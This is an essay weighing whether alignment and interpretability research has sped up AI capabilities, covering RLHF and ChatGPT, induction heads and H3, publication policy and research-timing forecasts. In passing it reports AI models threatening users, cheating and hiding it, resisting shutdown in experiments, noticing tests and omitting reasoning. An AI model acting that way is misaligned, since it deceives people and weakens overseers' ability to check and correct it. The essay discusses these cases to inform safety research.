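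Failed attempts suggest that models came to handle longer tasks partly by getting better at recovering from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model trained to reason before answering. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that hadn't worked, while o1 did so twice. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The two sets of failures aren't directly comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks.

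## Has this knowledge also made AI more capable?

A finding that helps people predict or control a model may also help them build a more capable one. People who worry about acceleration most often cite RLHF, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and H3, a type of network whose designers borrowed an idea from research on induction heads. Alignment research clearly contributed to both, but it is much harder to tell how long the same advances would have taken without it.

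### RLHF and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to AI companies' profits, because simpler training methods did nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it became important. He also expected safety research to cause only a small part of total progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up AI. His "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

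One critic found this baffling. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just started a race between Google and Microsoft. They thought the race was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that to RLHF.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly for other reasons. Anyone could try it easily, and OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, whereas the earlier models were meant for software developers. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model only to imitate good conversations.

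### Would simpler training have done as well?

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two earlier OpenAI models. The company made text-davinci-002 by training a model to imitate whichever of its own answers human reviewers had rated highest. It made text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better.

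Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI warned that it might have used different data for different models, so 003 could have been better for other reasons. Both models had also learned from human ratings. The comparisons therefore show roughly what reinforcement learning adds for a developer that already collects human feedback, and reinforcement learning is only part of what Christiano and his colleagues developed.

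Users disagreed about the size of the difference. One had run small Turing tests on 002, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Another expected a journalist or investor would have been equally excited by a model trained by imitation and given some clever prompting.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, that was hostile to some users. The critic took this as new evidence, relying on someone's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If the guess was right, a company that used the next best method had ended up with a product it could hardly sell. But Microsoft might just have trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which neither 002 nor an early version of Google's LaMDA did, although Google had also trained LaMDA without RLHF.

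Both sides may have been partly right. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about bad answers, because a few of them can embarrass it in the press. So RLHF could have made a product possible even if it barely changed the average answer.

### Who else would have built it?

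Christiano was confident that John Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. He pointed out that Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success.

The critic didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because he too cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up AI. The critic wanted examples from teams elsewhere with no connection to Christiano. The only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The objection is reasonable, but the lack of other teams in 2022 doesn't show how long they would have taken to appear once chatbots became valuable.

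Another commenter argued that Christiano couldn't take credit for RLHF's benefits to alignment if other people would have developed it anyway, and that he was responsible for the acceleration if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most scientific work only makes things happen sooner, and that this is valuable. But the commenter was right that the benefits and the harm depend on the same estimate of how much sooner RLHF arrived. Someone who says that RLHF brought useful knowledge forward by three years can't also say that it brought better products forward by only three weeks, unless the knowledge and the products would have come about in different ways.

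Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have gained less time than it seems. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested faster once they learned how capable the models were. One reader replied that it would be better still if people learned this and decided not to rush.

The objection to early work on RLHF that Christiano found most compelling was that researchers could have worked on something else and waited for RLHF to be developed anyway. He had hoped the work would lead quickly to better ways of supervising AI, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge. But most of these methods didn't work well even at GPT-3's size, and he had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the ones needed.

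### From $10 billion to a few weeks

The two sides eventually put numbers on their disagreement. The critic estimated that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, counting everything that large technology companies spent on it. If this total varies by about 50% from year to year, and half of that variation depends on how well particular products do, then products account for $50–125 billion of it. Attributing $10 billion to ChatGPT would give it 8–20% of the product share, which the critic thought plausible for by far the most successful AI product of recent years.

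Christiano had been using a much narrower definition of AI investment than the critic. Once he understood the critic's definition, he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion, which was only 2–5% of the total. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2–5% for one year would speed it up by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed one to two weeks, or less than one if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else he could think of, he estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

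The critic arrived at 8–16 weeks, starting from the same $10 billion.

| | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% of one year's total | 2–5% of one year's total |
| Effect of each extra dollar, compared with an average dollar spent on AI | No adjustment | 3–5 times as large |
| Delay if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

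The critic used a multiplier of three to five because much of the new money would go directly into building general AI, while a lot of ordinary AI spending goes into applications. Applied to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks, this gives 3–10 weeks. The rest of the critic's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition between companies. The critic called the multiplier a guess with huge uncertainty, and nobody offered data on the effects of competition. The final disagreement therefore had little to do with the $10 billion that started the argument.

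These delays are for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The critic's estimate becomes 4–8 weeks if half of the effect came from RLHF, and Christiano's becomes less than three days if only a tenth did. Both figures would be smaller if another company would soon have released a similar product. Christiano thought the public would have learned how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. If so, ChatGPT's release mattered less, but this is a weaker argument that RLHF mattered less, because OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4.

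The critic later raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after analysts at the bank UBS reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. The critic also worried about effects that are hard to measure in weeks, such as the possibility that governments might find AI harder to regulate with Google and Microsoft investing heavily in it. Someone else thought regulation could become easier, because large companies often like rules that burden their smaller rivals, and because startling products make the public more willing to support regulation.

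Even with that 50% added, the critic's highest figure is about five and a half months. That is a lot of time if people use it well, but the estimate doesn't support the idea that AI would still be in its infancy without RLHF. Christiano thought a better argument for blaming the safety community was that some of its members helped to train language models in the first place. That is an objection to what people worried about safety did at AI companies, whether or not it counts as alignment research.

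### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability can improve models more directly than RLHF does through its effect on investment. If researchers know which mechanism makes a network good at something, engineers can design a network that has this mechanism from the start or learns it with less training.

H3's designers did this in December 2022. They wanted an alternative to attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 takes 100 times as much. State-space models (SSMs) instead carry a running summary of the text, and the computation needed to train them grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of tokens. The same increase in length takes only about 13 times as much computation. But SSMs were worse than transformers at language.

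To find out why, the designers gave small networks artificial tasks, including one based on the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had found. The network saw a string of tokens and had to recall what had followed a particular token earlier. Existing SSMs were bad at this, so the designers built a layer that could do it:

output = Q × S₂(S₁(K) × V)

Q, K and V are lists of numbers computed from each token, as in attention, and × multiplies matching entries. S₁ shifts information from each token to the next, and S₂ keeps a running memory. In the earlier example of the cat that sat on the mat, S₁ moves the key for "cat" to the position of "sat", where the layer combines it with the value for "sat" and stores the result. When "cat" appears again, its query retrieves "sat" from the memory. This closely resembles the experiment in which Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with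 the previous token's key so that a single layer could perform induction.

H3 passed the artificial tests and nearly matched a transformer of the same size at predicting web text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer. The designers then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters and reported that these could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. The hybrids were far smaller than the best models of the time.

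The same line of research led to Hyena, whose designers also cited the work on induction heads, and then to Mamba, which reuses part of H3's structure. NVIDIA and IBM have since released open-weight models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use any of this work.

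The discovery of induction heads explains only part of H3's success. Researchers were already developing SSMs for language and other sequences before anyone described induction heads, and much of H3's speed came from better use of the hardware. Interpretability mainly contributed a test that took little compute and helped researchers see which small networks were worth making bigger. This is decent evidence that interpretability sped up AI progress, and also that the science was right, because a network that could perform induction turned out to be better at real language too.

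### A business built on looking inside

The startup Goodfire sells interpretability to companies that want better models. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's behaviour by retraining selected parts of its inner workings. In one application, it reduced hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). Goodfire also tries to extract knowledge from scientific models. It examined the company Prima Mente's model for studying how genes are switched on and off, and found a new class of biological signs of Alzheimer's disease.

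Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. That summer, Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. The talks ended without a sale, and in November Goodfire agreed to send researchers to OpenAI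 to watch its training runs.

The price shows that a leading developer thought interpretability might be very valuable, not that interpretability has made any frontier model more capable. OpenAI seems to have become interested because its models had misbehaved. Still, a tool that helps researchers find out why a training run is producing a dishonest model may also help them find out why one is producing a model that programs badly. If Goodfire's technology works well for the first purpose, OpenAI has good reason to try it for the second.

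### Whether to publish

H3 worried some alignment researchers, and in 2023 this led Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to ask whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research at all. They concluded that researchers should decide for each finding, by comparing how easily it could advance alignment with how easily it could advance capabilities. They recommend publishing widely if the capabilities risk is low, and showing the work first to a few trusted people and organisations if it is high.

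They warn against taking much comfort from experience, because a few publishing decisions probably have most of the impact. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do. They also suspect that interpretability had improved capabilities so little because it wasn't yet good enough to be much help to anyone, including alignment researchers.

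Nate Soares makes a similar argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability and didn't think the field was close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects researchers to come across such insights before they understand networks well enough to make AI safe, and he wants them to start working in private before they find any. They could share results through a network of people in different organisations who promise not to use them to build more capable models. Soares accepts that secrecy would slow the research down. He also considers it much more important to stop people from publishing research that directly improves capabilities than to keep interpretability research private.

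Chan gave the main reply to fears about H3. Other designers had credited interpretability for their ideas, but as far as Chan knew, none of those ideas had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Most clever additions to neural networks stop helping as the networks get larger. But Chan didn't conclude that people should publish everything. So few advances last that each case provides little evidence, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

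Chan's observation is harder to test now than it was in 2023. If Goodfire or a frontier company used interpretability to make a model much better at mathematics, it would have commercial reasons to keep the method secret, and anyone who agreed with Soares would have a further reason. The lack of a known major advance is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

Another commenter was unimpressed that interpretability had done little for capabilities, because it had done just as little for alignment. The commenter expected capabilities research to benefit first from any general discovery about networks, because more people work on it and its problems are easier. The commenter proposed studying something narrower, such as what a model values and how to change those values.

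This assumes that a discovery helps whichever side has more people to use it. Someone else pointed out that it might not, because one more way to make models more capable may add little if there are already many, while the first way to align a very capable model could be hugely important if none is known. Neel Nanda supported publishing for a different reason. He thought that alignment needs a large, active field of interpretability and that secrecy would prevent one from growing. He also thought that beginners in particular should stop worrying about accidentally speeding up AI.

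Openness can also help without great discoveries, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. One reader of Soares's post would prefer a world in which AI was six months further ahead after five years, provided that everyone had good tools for looking inside their models. That seems reasonable if the tools are reliable enough to catch a deceptive model, but tools like the sparse autoencoders of 2023 would not have justified the faster progress.

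Companies now face the same choice with measurements of their own progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought the industry urgently needed shared safety limits. Anthropic, in contrast, removed much of the evidence from METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research is moving. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Pachocki's figures show how fast OpenAI's models have improved but not how a competitor could match them.

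### Is the division real?

The dispute assumes that people can separate progress on alignment from progress on capabilities. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who also responded to Christiano's defence of RLHF, thinks this division is false. A reader of Soares's post similarly argued that effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, because being able to steer a powerful AI system is itself a powerful capability.

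RLHF fits this view well, because it made GPT-3 both better at following instructions and more useful. Nobody could have had one improvement without the other. The same is true of reducing hallucinations, since a model that makes up fewer facts is both more honest and a better product.

Nielsen's objection goes further than Richard Ngo's, which was only about sorting research into alignment and capabilities. If Nielsen is right, the two are hard to separate even in AI systems themselves. It would then make little sense to ask whether alignment research "leaks" into capabilities, because making a system do what people want is one way to make it more capable.

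Different kinds of research still have different effects. Making a model follow instructions better and halving the cost of training both make AI more useful, but cheaper training gives every developer a more powerful model for the same money, including those who don't care what it does. Christiano relied on this difference when he said that RLHF makes AI more useful without much improving the abilities most relevant to catastrophe. Researchers can also find out that a model is dangerous without learning how to make it better at anything. Nielsen's objection is strongest for training methods such as RLHF and weakest for research that only detects problems.

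### Do ideas matter more now?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress depends heavily on ideas as well as chips, so published ideas about neural networks could speed it up. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

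Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based on pre-training loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan thinks it is a good research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index.

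| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

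The table also suggests that RLHF may have contributed to acceleration in a way the 2023 arithmetic left out. The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 came after pre-training, largely from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's early RLHF projects had built much of what was needed to do reinforcement learning on language models. Some of that work may have made the later models easier to build, but there is no public estimate of how much. Pachocki also gives a different origin for reasoning models. He says GPT-4 turned out to be good at writing out its reasoning, which motivated OpenAI to train that ability directly.

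Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an idea that halves the compute needed is equivalent to between four and five months of progress, which is in the upper half of the critic's range for ChatGPT after the 50% increase (12–24 weeks). The idea would speed up progress that much only if it spread to the whole field and nobody else would have found it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki thinks that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years and that AI systems doing research may start finding them in large numbers as soon as 2027. If there are many such ideas, alignment researchers could come across one by accident. But if AI systems are about to find them all anyway, publishing one in 2026 makes it available only a year or so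 earlier.

Ideas also need computers to test them. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason why Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that companies also use compute for experiments, and models progress as proportional to

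(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both inputs makes it four times as fast. On this view, AI's contribution explains less than half of Anthropic's speed-up, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. This view also suggests that as AI produces more ideas, the most valuable findings will be the ones that show which ideas aren't worth testing. The induction test behind H3 was a small example, since it let the designers reject a network before paying to train it on real text.

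The largest past gains in algorithms didn't come from alignment research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the progress to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced while doing ordinary language research, and to a 2022 correction in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because it also includes better training data.

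Better data may even have contributed more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took public model designs and datasets for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using all sorts of combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and used fairly easy tests, so the ratio could be different at the frontier. But if it is even roughly right, a general understanding of what models learn from training data could speed up AI more than another model design like H3 would. Researchers who study misaligned models are trying to gain that understanding, yet Soares, Hobbhahn and Chan directed their warnings at people who study circuits.

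## Is better understanding a reason to do this work now?

Suppose alignment research has taught people a lot about neural networks and has brought powerful AI only a few weeks closer. It still doesn't follow that people should do more of it now. That conclusion needs four more premises:

1. The knowledge helps with alignment. Curve detectors are good science, but it isn't clear how knowing about them would stop a model from lying.
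2. It arrives before people need it.
3. It lasts until then. A fact about GPT-4o is of little use if it's false of the models that matter.
4. Its benefits outweigh any acceleration.

Someone who values the knowledge for its own sake can skip the first three, but not the fourth. The second and third also conflict, because an early finding leaves more time to use it but also more time for it to become outdated.

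### Research that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares uses a toy model to explain why timing matters. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

If powerful AI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. If research then completes all 900 divisible person-years of work but brings AI two years closer, the field still fails with 90% of the work done, because the remaining pieces take 25 years and only 24 are available.

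The result depends on how much time there was to spare. If AI is 40 years away, losing two years makes no difference in this model, and if it's 20 years away, the field fails either way. Nobody knows the date, so it makes sense to use probabilities. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 16 and 36 years from now, the chance of having at least 25 years is 55%. Bringing every date forward by two years lowers it to 45%. That is a large drop, but research that completed the divisible part would justify it if nobody else were going to do that part. Soares thinks the divisible part isn't what holds the field back.

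Soares's rule of thumb is that many people can share work that is close to observing how current models behave, but not work that needs new concepts. He thinks fields such as quantum physics sometimes needed a new generation of researchers, trained on a flawed version of the ideas, to find a better one. By this rule, most fine-tuning experiments and most safety tests can be divided among many people. For example, many teams repeated the insecure-code experiment with other data and models, and none had to wait for the others to finish.

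It's harder to say which work is serial. Cammarata's new reading of the cat-and-car neuron took years to appear, but a few more people might have found it sooner. Slow progress doesn't prove that a problem needs a fixed number of years. The 25-year figure is also invented, although Soares considers it optimistic.

Soares doesn't object to all alignment research that might speed up AI. He is more positive about theoretical work on agents because he thinks it addresses the part of alignment work that must be done serially. One reader worried that the comparison is so vague that people can reach whichever conclusion favours their own work. That worry applies equally to Soares's preference for theory.

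### The case for studying the newest models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Some serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI (which uses a model's own judgements to reduce the need for human feedback), only work on large models. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow, and any evidence that large models are dangerous will probably have to come from studying them. Anthropic accepted that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research could hasten the release of dangerous technology.

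*The Checklist*, a plan written from Anthropic's perspective, likewise treats access to frontier technology as necessary for the company's safety work. On this view, a botched pre-training run would also set back safety.

Some evidence supports this view. Christiano found that most of the supervision methods he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well even at GPT-3's size. Another example is models' ability to recognise when they are being tested, which nobody could have studied properly in a model too weak to do it.

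*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* goes further and defends capabilities research itself. It argues that postponing this research might let faster computers and better neuroscience produce a sudden burst of progress later, with little time to study the results. In its view, working on capabilities now would spread the progress over a longer period. It cites the example of Redwood Research, a safety group whose experiments on language models would have been impossible before those models existed.

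A commenter replied that the argument works only if capabilities research now makes later progress more gradual. Otherwise, the commenter argued, bringing AI forward by some number of years is like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for that long, because they would face the same AI without the work they could have done in those years.

Another commenter used made-up numbers to compare two options for alignment researchers. They could have ten years, with the relevant kind of AI available only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year without that AI is worth a fraction v of a year with it, the first option is worth 8v + 2 and the second is worth 6, so they are equal when v is ½. Someone who thinks researchers can do more than half as much without that AI as with it should prefer to wait for it.

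Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the choice has changed since then. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the book's website, they concede that the need for something to study was a somewhat better argument for racing ahead in 2015, but say there is now enough to occupy researchers for decades. Nobody knows exactly why Sydney threatened users, or why models have cheated and tried to hide it, or resisted being shut down in experiments. They write that any executive who built AI just to make alignment research possible has succeeded and can stop.

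They are clearly right that a lot is left to study, but it may not include the right things. A researcher who had stopped at GPT-3, for example, would have missed models that recognise when they are being tested. If Soares is right that theories of today's models will fail once a model could actually take power, even decades of studying those models might not be enough, though that time would give researchers a chance to work out where their theories stop applying.

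The two sides disagree about whether to build the next model, but both want people to study the current ones. So neither gives a reason to delay alignment research that can be done on existing models.

### What has carried over so far

Whether knowledge of current models will last is partly a question about the past. Several findings are old enough to compare with later or larger models:

| Earlier finding | What happened later |
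|---|---|
| Induction heads in small transformers | Present throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku, some with looser matching |
| Swapping an intermediate step changes the answer (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Worked on 70% of similar questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned | Stronger in GPT-4.1, but inconsistent across open models |
| Pushing too hard on a learned reward lowers quality | The same formula fits newer methods such as DPO |
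| Autoencoder scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one | The gap narrowed in larger models |
| Testers can measure how often a model misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to zero, partly because it noticed the tests |

Findings about mechanisms and the effects of training have mostly carried over to newer systems, at least in outline. Measuring tools have held up poorly. For example, METR and AISI both ran out of hard enough tasks. A method can also be useful after people replace it, as Anthropic says RLHF was for Constitutional AI.

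That makes it reasonable to study mechanisms early and to expect to repeat measurements for every generation of models. But all the models in the table are neural networks that people designed and trained in roughly similar ways. If AI systems start inventing very different designs, how well findings carried over between past models will be a poor guide to how well they carry over to new ones.

### If AI soon does much of the research

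Soares's figure of 25 years applies if people do the thinking. In autumn 2026, companies and forecasters published evidence about how soon AI might do it instead, and their conclusions differed widely.

The most influential evidence was METR's November report on Anthropic. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gives 1.9. Other methods give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

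METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this. It also warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's staff still direct most of the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, they said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae says METR treated this as very weak evidence.

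The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

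Their simple extrapolations and their main model give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported in January that the group had just pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that fail if development takes longer.

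The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its research, although AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. Its index of model quality rose by 0.118 points a month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't rule out a modest acceleration. It also conflicts with METR's result less than the headlines suggest, because the two results describe different companies and METR's range starts at 1.3.

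Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This is the right kind of evidence, though Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, asks for much more and better evidence.

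If Naam is right, people will have more time to do alignment research but less help from AI. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a research programme that takes people even five years will finish too late unless companies pause or AI can shorten it. AI researchers could work faster than people, which might shorten Soares's 25 years considerably. But if the serial part of the research is slow because each generation has to unlearn its teachers' mistaken ideas, AI systems trained on those ideas might have the same trouble.

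Another reason to wait is that AI systems may later be able to do this research themselves. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment. A finding that takes a year now might then take a few weeks, so people would gain little by making it now.

If people wait for an AI researcher to do this work, they would need to know whether to trust it before it starts. It might cheat, or hide mistakes in research on how to supervise its own successors. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when each model helps to build the next one sooner, people have less time to check it first. They therefore need to know how models cheat, recognise tests and leave things out of their written reasoning more urgently than they need a general theory of networks, even if the theory would be better science.

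It's also uncertain whether AI will speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that existing data may not answer. Alignment research may benefit less, because AI improves fastest at tasks that a program can check. A program can check whether a new model scores higher on a mathematics test, but experts still disagree about whether a neuron has one meaning. Some alignment research is easier to automate, however, as when Claude wrote training data and practised against a monitor.

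A pause on building stronger models would change these calculations, because researchers could study the existing models without using up the time they need. Dario Amodei called in September for developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who had defended his work on RLHF, now wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

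### A hypothetical comparison

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away. People do one unit of useful alignment research a month in the first year, and AI assistants raise this to ten in the second. A project that people could do now would produce knowledge worth six units, but only half would still apply to the final models, so the gain is three units. The project would also bring dangerous AI half a month closer.

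The first row below assumes that the lost half-month comes from the first year. Each later row changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Only a fifth of the knowledge still applies | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| The project brings AI a whole month closer | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| The lost half-month comes from the second year | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
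| The same, but assistants only double the rate | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |

Doubling the acceleration matters less here than which year loses the time. A one-off improvement in training would probably bring the assistants and the dangerous AI forward together, shortening the first year. A discovery that mainly helps AI systems improve their successors would shorten the second year, when each month is worth ten times as much. If an essential piece of alignment research needed the full two years, as in Soares's model, losing half a month from either year would be fatal and the three units wouldn't help. If no essential piece needs that long, the project is worthwhile as long as the lost time would have produced fewer than six units a month.
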